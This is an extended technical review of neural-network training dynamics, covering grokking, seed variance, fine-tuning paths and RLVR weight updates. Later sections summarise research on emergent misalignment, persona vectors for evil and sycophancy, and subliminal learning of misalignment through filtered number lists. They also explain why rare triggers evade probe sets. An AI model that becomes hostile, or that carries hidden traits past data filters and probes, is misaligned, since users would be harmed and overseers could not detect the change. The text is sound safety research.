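| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each output token | 51% | 0% |
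| Loss split among the 50 largest weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Loss split along Hessian directions | 97% | 35.5% |

With random digits, nearly half of all tens and hundreds places involve a carry, so 51% is hardly better than chance. A "late" breakthrough is one that came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however small the acceleration. The 3.1% for random directions shows that the method doesn't automatically find late breakthroughs, but the 35.5% doesn't measure their size. The ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed comparatively smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues found sharp changes in the contribution of particular weight directions, which is weaker evidence than a sharp change in the model's answers.

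Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as nouns in a certain position. They refined these descriptions by hand. The method needs frequent checkpoints and repeated Hessian calculations, and they have not yet applied it to large models.

### Grokking as slow motion

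In grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect. Researchers first saw it in small networks that learned modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The training loss barely changes during the delay, but the weights keep moving.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, explains the movement with a model that has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It sees a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2, so every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss. Only (1, 1) adds other numbers correctly. The training objective is

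(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where the second term is weight decay. Under gradient flow, the sum w₁ + w₂ approaches its final value at the rate 4 + 2λ, while the difference w₂ − w₁ shrinks at the rate 2λ. If λ is small, the model fits the example quickly and then creeps along the line.

With λ = 0.01 and a start at (−1, 1), the model is near (0.03, 1.96) by time 2 and gives 1.99 for 1 + 1 and 9.9 for 3 + 5. The answer to 3 + 5 then falls smoothly, but rounded to a whole number, it is 10 until about time 13, 9 until about time 65 and 8 after that. The correct rounded answer appears suddenly, long after the training error has almost vanished, although the model never sped up. Making λ ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer.

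Musat proves a general version. The proof assumes squared-error loss, gradient flow, a smooth network with at least as many weights as there are output values to fit, and weights that already fit the training data perfectly. It also takes the limit as λ goes to zero. In that limit the weights stay as close as one likes to the zero-loss set, and near the set the gradient of the loss is almost at right angles to it. The loss therefore holds the weights on the set without pushing them along it, and weight decay does the rest:

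dθ/dt ≈ −2λPθ

Here P keeps only the part of θ that points along the zero-loss set. The model moves in the direction that reduces the norm (the length of the weight vector) fastest while keeping the loss at zero. Musat notes that Boursier and colleagues independently proved a similar result.

The theorem predicts where the weights go, but not whether the model generalises there. A smaller norm helps only when the simpler-looking solution is also the correct one. If the hidden rule in the toy example were 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, the training example would be the same, but the early point near (0, 2) would be almost right and the drift would make the model's predictions worse.

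Musat's theory apparently explains why networks learning modular addition can fit the training data long before they generalize. Musat simulated a two-layer network that added numbers modulo 37 and was trained on 70% of the possible pairs. At every step, the simulation updated the first layer using an equation derived from the theory and set the second layer to fit the training data exactly, so training loss was always zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. The first layer had arranged the numbers in circles, as trained networks do on this task. The theory doesn't cover cross-entropy loss, and its equation for the first layer applies only to two-layer networks.

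Other experiments complicate the role of the norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition and recorded the weight norm when test accuracy rose. For a given task size and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% as they changed the amount of training data. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at values between 0.85 and 1.15 times this one. The networks grokked at every norm in that range, and each increase of 0.1 in the multiple roughly doubled the time they took. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect.

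Since the norm was constant in those runs, its decline can't be necessary for grokking. A drift towards smaller norm may still explain the delay in ordinary training with weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a theoretical paper by the same group, derives a delay proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after grokking, divided by the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. But Truong and colleagues also cite studies in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norm increased. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), also by the group, compares runs with matched norms and suggests that a change in the internal representations is a more immediate signal of grokking than the norm.

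In each account, much of the change happens before the test score moves. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work by Neel Nanda and others, who found the circuit that performs modular addition and showed that measures of its progress improved smoothly before the jump. As with the induction circuit, Nanda and others had to know the finished circuit before they could measure its progress.

### Successful and failed runs

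Suppose that a successful run scores 90% on some task and a failed run scores 10%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% and 90% equally |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% |

The mean score across runs rises steadily with model size, yet no run scores 50%. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 10% to 90% somewhere in the middle of the size range, and the jump could appear at a different size with a different seed.

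In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in February 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

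There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. Highly successful runs first appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Training only one run at each size would therefore tend to overestimate the size that the task requires.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. Because this measure is continuous, the clusters were not an artefact of exact-match scoring.

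Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be too expensive, so to study larger models the researchers retrained part of an existing one. They gave new random weights to the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached 25% with only 10% exam questions.

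In the 10% mixture, the log-likelihoods of the answers also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text did not split. However, much of the jump has to do with the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects. All the runs shared most of their initial weights, so independently trained models might differ more.

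In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can't swim will bark", the first gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" and the second gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" On test sentences that distinguish the rules, most six-layer networks followed the first and scored 100%, but some followed the second and scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

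Mao and colleagues found that their image classifiers followed nearly the same path regardless of seed, but they mapped those paths using the training images. Runs that agree on familiar inputs can still disagree on inputs for which the training data does not determine the answer.

Averaging successful and failed runs together can make improvement look like decline. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of increasing widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

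### Random timing in Pythia

Zhao and colleagues varied model size and training data, so their results don't show when in a run a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Each test was one prompt with one correct next token. The tasks were to copy a string, repeat a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and identify which of two people in a sentence receives something.

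A capability's date was the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most likely one. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never reached this point, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The date varied widely between seeds of the same size, and larger models were earlier on average. The criterion is a threshold, but the probability of the correct token also jumped from a very low value to a much higher one between neighbouring checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so the change was fast but not necessarily instantaneous.

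Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause in the attention heads. They copied one head's attention pattern (how strongly it draws on each earlier token) from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint just before it, left everything else unchanged, and measured the effect on the correct token's probability. They repeated this for every head, then copied the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together, which recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, much like the pair of heads in an induction circuit.

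This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because it shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the information once its attention heads supplied it. But the 16 heads were chosen using the same prompt on which the recovery was measured, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Different copying prompts also gave partly different heads. In the seven 410-million-weight models that solved all the prompts, two sets of 16 heads shared an average of 23% of their combined members, compared with about 5% for random sets. The capability also appeared at different times for different prompts, so averaging over prompts would smooth out the jump.

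The copied patterns don't explain why the heads took so long to learn them. To study this delay, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one task, the input was 16 bits, and each output bit indicated whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss went through plateaus like those near saddles, and each drop came when the model learned one more output bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

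Adding a bias that steered attention toward the right input bits removed the plateaus, and the model learned almost at once. With eight relevant bits instead of three, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias and finished in under 1,000 with it. Learning which bits to attend to was therefore the slow part of these tasks.

The hardest patterns to learn were those in which about half of the input bits mattered, possibly because there are more of them to choose from. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16, and the model learned that case easily. Longer inputs made learning harder even when the rule stayed the same. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models learned nothing in 10,000 steps unless they had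 the bias.

More attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads give more chances of success. This is consistent with the shorter plateaus that Zhang and colleagues found when they added heads to a simplified attention model. The Pythia results cover only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights. The correct patterns in the artificial tasks depended on position, whereas many patterns in language depend on content.

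### What a single run can establish

One run with frequent checkpoints is enough to test whether a jump comes from a threshold in the metric, to separate the curves of different examples, and to look for slow change before the jump. Interventions such as copying attention patterns can also show which internal change caused the jump in that run.

One successful run is very weak evidence of how often other runs would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Even ten successes out of ten, the result for copying at 160 million weights, are compatible with a rate as low as 74%. If a small and a large model each succeed half the time and we compare one run of each, the small one will fail and the large one will succeed in a quarter of cases, and the ability will seem to have emerged with size.

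A failed run is weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn the task. Another seed might succeed, or the same run might with more training. The failed checkpoint may also already contain most of what it needs to do the task. The Pythia checkpoints did, since giving 16 heads new attention patterns was enough to produce the right answer.

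## Fine-tuning as a short path from a trained model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model usually has most of the skills it needs already, so its path through parameter space can be short. When the weights change little enough, the outputs change almost in proportion to the change in the weights. One can then ask which direction the weights moved in, and whether that direction alone accounts for the model's new behaviour.

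LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, limits the number of directions from the start. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction built from two thin matrices. In the smallest version, rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors, a and b, and the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + b(a · x)

The correction adds b to the activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next), scaled by how far x points along a. A rank-1 change to the weights can therefore change the activations in only one direction.

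### How learning one example changes the others

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out what a single training step on one example does to the model's output on another. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities p. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on example u. Its log-probabilities on another example, o, change by

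Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The gap G(u) is p(u) minus a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. K is the tangent kernel, with a row and a column for each class, and it determines how the update on u changes the logits of o. Since probabilities must sum to one, A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for o. The formula's error is of order η². Ren compares the calculation to force analysis in mechanics, with G as the source of the force.

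For example, suppose the model gives u probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. With η = 0.1 and K equal to the identity matrix, the logits of o change by 0.05, −0.03 and −0.02. If the current probabilities for o are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the weighted average of these changes is −0.012. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives log-probability changes of 0.062, −0.018 and −0.008. On handwritten digits, Ren found that training on a 4 made the model more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on its predictions for a 0.

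The formula explains why predictions for a mislabelled example often take an indirect path to the wrong label. In Ren's experiment with artificial data, they first moved towards the true class probabilities and then turned towards the wrong label. Early in training, many similar examples with correct labels have large gaps, so updates on them move the prediction towards the true probabilities. Their gaps shrink as the model learns them, until updates on the mislabelled example itself cause most of the change in its prediction.

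Fine-tuning methods that lower the probability of bad answers can also shift probability from other answers to the most likely one, an effect Ren calls squeezing. Suppose four possible answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a large step pushes down the last one. With η = 1 and K equal to the identity, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third answers become less likely even though the training signal didn't penalize them. The step raises the logits of the first three answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer's logit rises the most.

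Adding up such steps over a run requires an assumption about how K changes. Ren assumes only that the ranking of which examples influence each other most stays fairly stable, which held in the digit experiment after a messy start.

### A low-dimensional path that keeps turning

If fine-tuning followed a fixed plane, one could find the plane at the starting checkpoint and predict the rest of the path. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested this by making two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, forget a task and relearn it. They trained LoRA corrections on a mixture of tasks, then on one task until performance on another fell, and finally on the mixture again for 50 steps. The net movement in the last phase is the recovery displacement.

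The first ten recovery steps spanned a space that contained about 77% of this displacement, measured by squared length. The main gradient directions for the forgotten task at the start of recovery contained only 15%. In a random walk of 50 equal steps, the first ten would contain about 20%, so the recovery paths were much more consistent in direction than a random walk. In a separate transformer with half a million weights, the task's gradient directions did not stay fixed, and their overlap with the initial directions fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps.

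It is less clear whether a model has to leave the initial plane to recover. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko confined the small transformer to that plane, it reached 10% accuracy, against 30% without the restriction. For the LoRA models, the restriction made little difference. Training inside the plane improved accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 6.0 for unrestricted training, while training inside the space of the first ten steps gained only 1.2. The researchers set the LoRA result aside as artificial, but it does suggest that the route a run takes need not be the only one available. The difference between the route taken and the routes available also mattered in the dispute over small subspaces.

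The finding that gradients span few directions also weakened in larger models. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the estimated number of directions was about the same as for random vectors put through the same procedure.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Many recent papers on fine-tuning paths study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce solutions that someone else has written.

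*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Much of this difference comes from rounding. The models store their weights in a format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so rounding erases very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change.

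The positions of the visible changes still followed a pattern. Five reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes also tended to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each original weight matrix. Training only the principal half of the weights slowed learning. Freezing the large principal weights and training the remaining 70% or so gave nearly the same result as full training.

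Zhu and colleagues conclude that the shape of the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning away from directions of high curvature. They used the principal weights as a proxy for curvature, because measuring it directly would have taken too much compute. To test whether the model's shape was the cause, they rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of two layers without changing the model's function. The overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. However, a rotation also changes which weights represent a given direction, so some overlap would be lost even if the model learned in the same way.

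Update size may explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that supervised updates were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. Smaller updates are more likely to be lost to rounding and to leave the main structure of a matrix intact.

### Can early checkpoints predict later ones?

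Cai and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning moves a model in a simple and predictable way. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the trained and original weights and kept only its best rank-1 approximation, scaled up to the size of the full update. Models with these simplified updates averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy, but a smaller share of the improvement from training. If training raises accuracy from 73.9% to 88.5%, a loss of 1% of the final accuracy is about 6% of the gain.

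Their method for skipping the later part of training, AlphaRL, fits a linear relation between the rank-1 updates and accuracy at early checkpoints, then calculates the update that should correspond to full accuracy. After 40% of training with the DAPO algorithm, the extrapolated model averaged 53.3% over six benchmarks, within 0.1 points of full training. With the RLOO algorithm, the extrapolated model averaged 48.5%, compared with 50.8% for full training, and scored 17.9% compared with 27.5% on the difficult AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

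Later papers disagree about how far the linear pattern holds. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extrapolating the weights matched standard training and was 6.1 times faster. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested straight-line prediction on four models, using the first ten checkpoints of each run to predict the rank-1 updates at the next five. For over half of the parameter updates, the straight line did worse than always predicting the average of the true values. They replaced it with a learned nonlinear predictor and report a 37.5% reduction in computation.

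Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, returned to straight lines with a method called RELEX. It looks for one direction that best describes the movement of a weight matrix over many checkpoints, fits a line to the position along it, and extends the line. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems for 500 steps and gave RELEX only the first 15–20%. The scores on the MATH benchmark were:

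| Model | Before training | Full training | RELEX | AlphaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 85.0% |

Cai and colleagues use "rank-1" to mean that the update at one checkpoint is a rank-1 matrix, though its direction can change between checkpoints. Wei and colleagues use it to mean that the path is a straight line, though its direction can be a matrix of any rank. A path can have either property without the other, so the failed predictions of Chen and colleagues don't directly contradict the success of RELEX.

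Wei and colleagues also report that position along the main direction was nearly linear in training time, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. But even a high-dimensional random walk would give an R² almost that high. In the same analysis, the walk's main direction would account for 81% of the total squared displacement. The position along it would follow the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96.

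The benchmark scores are better evidence, because extending a random walk would not make a model better at mathematics. They show that the early direction is useful, but not that it predicts the path. When Wei and colleagues extended the line from the first 50 steps to step 1,000, the RELEX models kept improving, although the real runs had levelled off by step 500. Extending the raw weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model directly gave 70.7%, so finding the main direction first added about one point. The method worked on three related models and mathematical tasks, but these results don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

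### Emergent misalignment

A short path can also lead to unintended behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. This broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

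Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. The models gave up to 40% misaligned answers while remaining coherent. A single rank-1 LoRA correction was enough to produce the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The vector b, which the correction adds to the activations, changed direction abruptly during training. When they scaled up the corrections saved at successive checkpoints, misaligned answers also rose sharply around the same point in training.

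A vector's direction can turn quickly even when the weights move smoothly. Suppose one component of b stays at 1 while a second, perpendicular component starts at 0.001 and grows as e^t. Over the first 4.6 units of time, the second component grows a hundredfold to 0.1, and b turns by less than 6°. Over the next 4.6 units, it grows another hundredfold to 10, and b turns from 6° to 84°. This kind of growth occurs near a saddle, though the example doesn't establish that a saddle caused the turn in the Qwen model.

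The same group then looked for a shared direction in the activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on different datasets and with larger LoRA corrections. The models may still have followed different paths through parameter space, since different weight changes can shift activations in the same direction.

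A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can become harmful in general, even though bad advice about medicine alone would satisfy the training data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reports training a model to give bad advice only about medicine, which required penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. For a given size of weight change, the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one. When the penalty was removed and training continued, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment. The shortest path to the required answers apparently involved a broader change in behaviour.

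### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others (2025) used activation directions to track character traits. To find the direction for a trait, they instructed a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

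They then fine-tuned the models on many datasets and measured how far the average activations had moved along each vector. The shift along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Projecting the training data onto the vectors also helped predict the shift before training. Each vector gives only one coordinate of the model's behaviour, so the measurement works only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

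Adding the vector to the activations during training reduced the unwanted shift. The force analysis suggests why this counterintuitive method can work. If the added vector already makes the training answers more likely, the gap G is smaller, so training pushes the weights less in that direction. The researchers remove the vector when training ends.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a more direct link between a step in the weights and a direction in the activations. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, they compared the activation shift from one gradient step with a vector built by contrasting true and false statements. The cosine similarity between them reached 0.58 in the later layers, and adding either the shift or the vector to the activations changed the model's answers in a similar way. The agreement disappeared when the learning rate was ten times larger, as expected if the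 link depends on a small step.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, gives a surprising example of fine-tuning that moves a model in an unnoticed direction. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on it. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning a model on numbers from a misaligned model made it misaligned too. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models.

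An argument in parameter space shows how this can happen. Let the teacher and the student both start at θ₀, and let T be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small gradient step on T, which moves it by δ = −ε∇T. Now choose any inputs, such as requests for numbers, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs on them change by about Jδ. If the student takes one step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs, it moves by

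Δθ = η JᵀJδ

The change in the student's trait loss is therefore

∇T · Δθ = −(η/ε) ‖Jδ‖²

This can't be positive. Unless the teacher's step left its outputs on these inputs unchanged, the student moves towards the trait, even though the inputs are unrelated to it.

If the student starts from different weights, its own derivatives replace one of the two copies of J. The expression is then no longer a square and can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the difference with small digit classifiers. They trained a student on images of random noise to match extra outputs of its teacher that had no connection with digits. The student then recognised over half of real digits, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

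The change is hard to detect from the training data because many different changes to the weights produce the same outputs there. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both initially zero. The trait is its output on the input (1, 0), and the training input is (0.6, 0.8). A teacher with weights (0.1, 0) gives 0.1 on the trait and 0.06 on the training input. Gradient descent brings the student to (0.036, 0.048), which matches the teacher's 0.06 and gives 0.036 on the trait. A model with weights (0, 0.075) would also give 0.06 on the training input, but 0 on the trait. An observer who used only the training input as a probe set could not tell this model from the student.

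In real number lists, the signal consists of slight shifts in the probabilities of many tokens relative to the original model's, so a filter that searches for words about owls can't detect it. The proof covers only a single small training step by a student whose teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, and the student trained for many steps. Still, the failures of transfer between different base models support the idea that the signal depends on a shared starting point.

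## What the trajectory picture leaves out

A model that has developed a preference for owls through training on number lists may look almost unchanged on a probe set of number lists. Its weights determine its behaviour on every input, but nobody can read that behaviour from the weights, and the weights don't include the optimiser's running averages.

### Behaviour outside the probe set

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. A second test measured their grasp of grammar, for example by swapping subject and object. "The doctor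 visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, and accuracy on such questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The scores on the usual test didn't show this difference, though the full outputs may have, since models with equal accuracy can still disagree on individual examples.

Pretraining seeds matter in a similar way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates on individual harmful prompts in 150 small language models. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from runs with different seeds.

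A larger probe set helps when someone has already thought of the kind of input on which models might differ, but it helps much less with a rare trigger. If a model behaves differently on one input in a million, a random probe set of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the difference. The set would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, randomly sampling such text won't find it.

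A good result on one extra test also does not always carry over to the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares seeds by certified robustness, a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input alters the classifier's answer. The seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another when the networks were trained on handwritten digits, but the correlation between test sets fell as low as 31.1% for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

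The weights can show some of the differences between models that the usual test misses. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and others to the BERT experiment. Some copies used grammar, while others relied on something close to counting shared words. Sorting the copies by linear mode connectivity gave essentially the same two groups, so the two strategies lay in separate valleys of the loss. But connectivity alone isn't enough to tell which valley contains the models that use grammar.

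*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a model's internal activity on familiar inputs to predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. In one task, models classified strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. Models with hierarchical attention patterns on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. These patterns predicted the rule even when the model didn't rely on them to apply it.

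### Different computations with the same outputs

The two-weight model has the same output of 1, the same sharpness and the same tangent kernel at (2, ½) and (½, 2). But if a disturbance adds 0.1 to the value that the first neuron passes to the second, the output is off by 0.05 at (2, ½) and by 0.2 at (½, 2). *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses this situation in deep linear networks, where solutions with the same outputs and the lowest possible error can differ in their internal representations and sensitivity to noise.

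He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in trained networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They studied 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and had learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. To find the hidden units that carried this information, they ran a network on one sequence and replaced some units' activations with those from a second sequence. The replacement succeeded if the output switched to the answer for the second sequence. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which the replacement succeeded more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

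GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to identify who receives something in a sentence. Five other models of the same architecture, which differed from one another only in seed, each needed two.

Circuit size also changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. In one language model, the number of heads needed to reach a 95% success rate went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The computation may have changed very little, since the count rises from two to three even if the best pair's success rate only slips from 95.1% to 94.9%.

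Interventions on the inside of a network can settle questions that its outputs can't, but it takes a certain number of them. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the network's true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which a claim is false. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α, He and colleagues show that an experimenter needs on average at least

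log(1/α) / D

trials. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with identical outputs at a given delay, so experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay have D = 0. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

For claims about circuit size, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so a gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many trials. He and colleagues predicted how many trials they would need for 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They established 220 of the claims, and 89% of those took a number of trials within the predicted range.

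Two networks may follow the same algorithm using different parts. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which high-level mechanisms stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons involved changed considerably. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and relates it to the similarity of the networks' internal representations. Such a criterion could show whether a network whose circuit changes during training has also changed its algorithm.

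### When the problem changes during training

Developers often change the mixture of training data partway through a run, and the loss then depends on time as well as on the weights. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² + ∂L/∂t

The first term comes from the model's movement and the second from the change in the data. Suppose the two-weight model rests at (1, 1) with target 1, and the target changes to 2. The loss jumps from 0 to ½ and the sharpness falls from 2 to 1, although the model hasn't moved. Whether a point is a minimum or a saddle therefore depends on the dataset, and so does its LLC estimate. The outputs on a fixed probe set don't depend on the loss, so we can still compare the model's positions in behaviour space before and after the switch.

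In this toy model, training on an earlier target doesn't change the endpoint. Gradient flow conserves a² − b² whatever the target, so from (1, 0) it ends at about (1.60, 1.25) for target 2, whether or not the model was trained on target 1 first. Real models are more sensitive to the order of training. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in their last 1% of tokens, but refused different requests after identical later training.

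In reinforcement learning, the training data depends on the model's current weights. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001 and makes 16 attempts, all 16 fail 98.4% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. At a probability of 0.1, all 16 fail only 18.5% of the time. With fixed problems and a fixed checker, the expected reward is still a fixed function of the weights, so the idea of a landscape still applies. The landscape changes if developers retrain the model that assigns the rewards, or choose new problems according to what the model can already do. Saving each batch of generated solutions with the checkpoint would at least let researchers reconstruct what the model was training on at that point.

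### When the space itself changes

Adding a weight c to the toy model changes its output from ab to abc. If c starts at 1, the output is initially the same, so the path in behaviour space is unbroken, while the path in parameter space continues in three dimensions instead of two. But the output now moves 1.5 times as fast for the same error, because the tangent kernel rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 3 at (1, 1, 1). In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the activations, so engineers can insert a new layer without changing the outputs if its update starts at zero.

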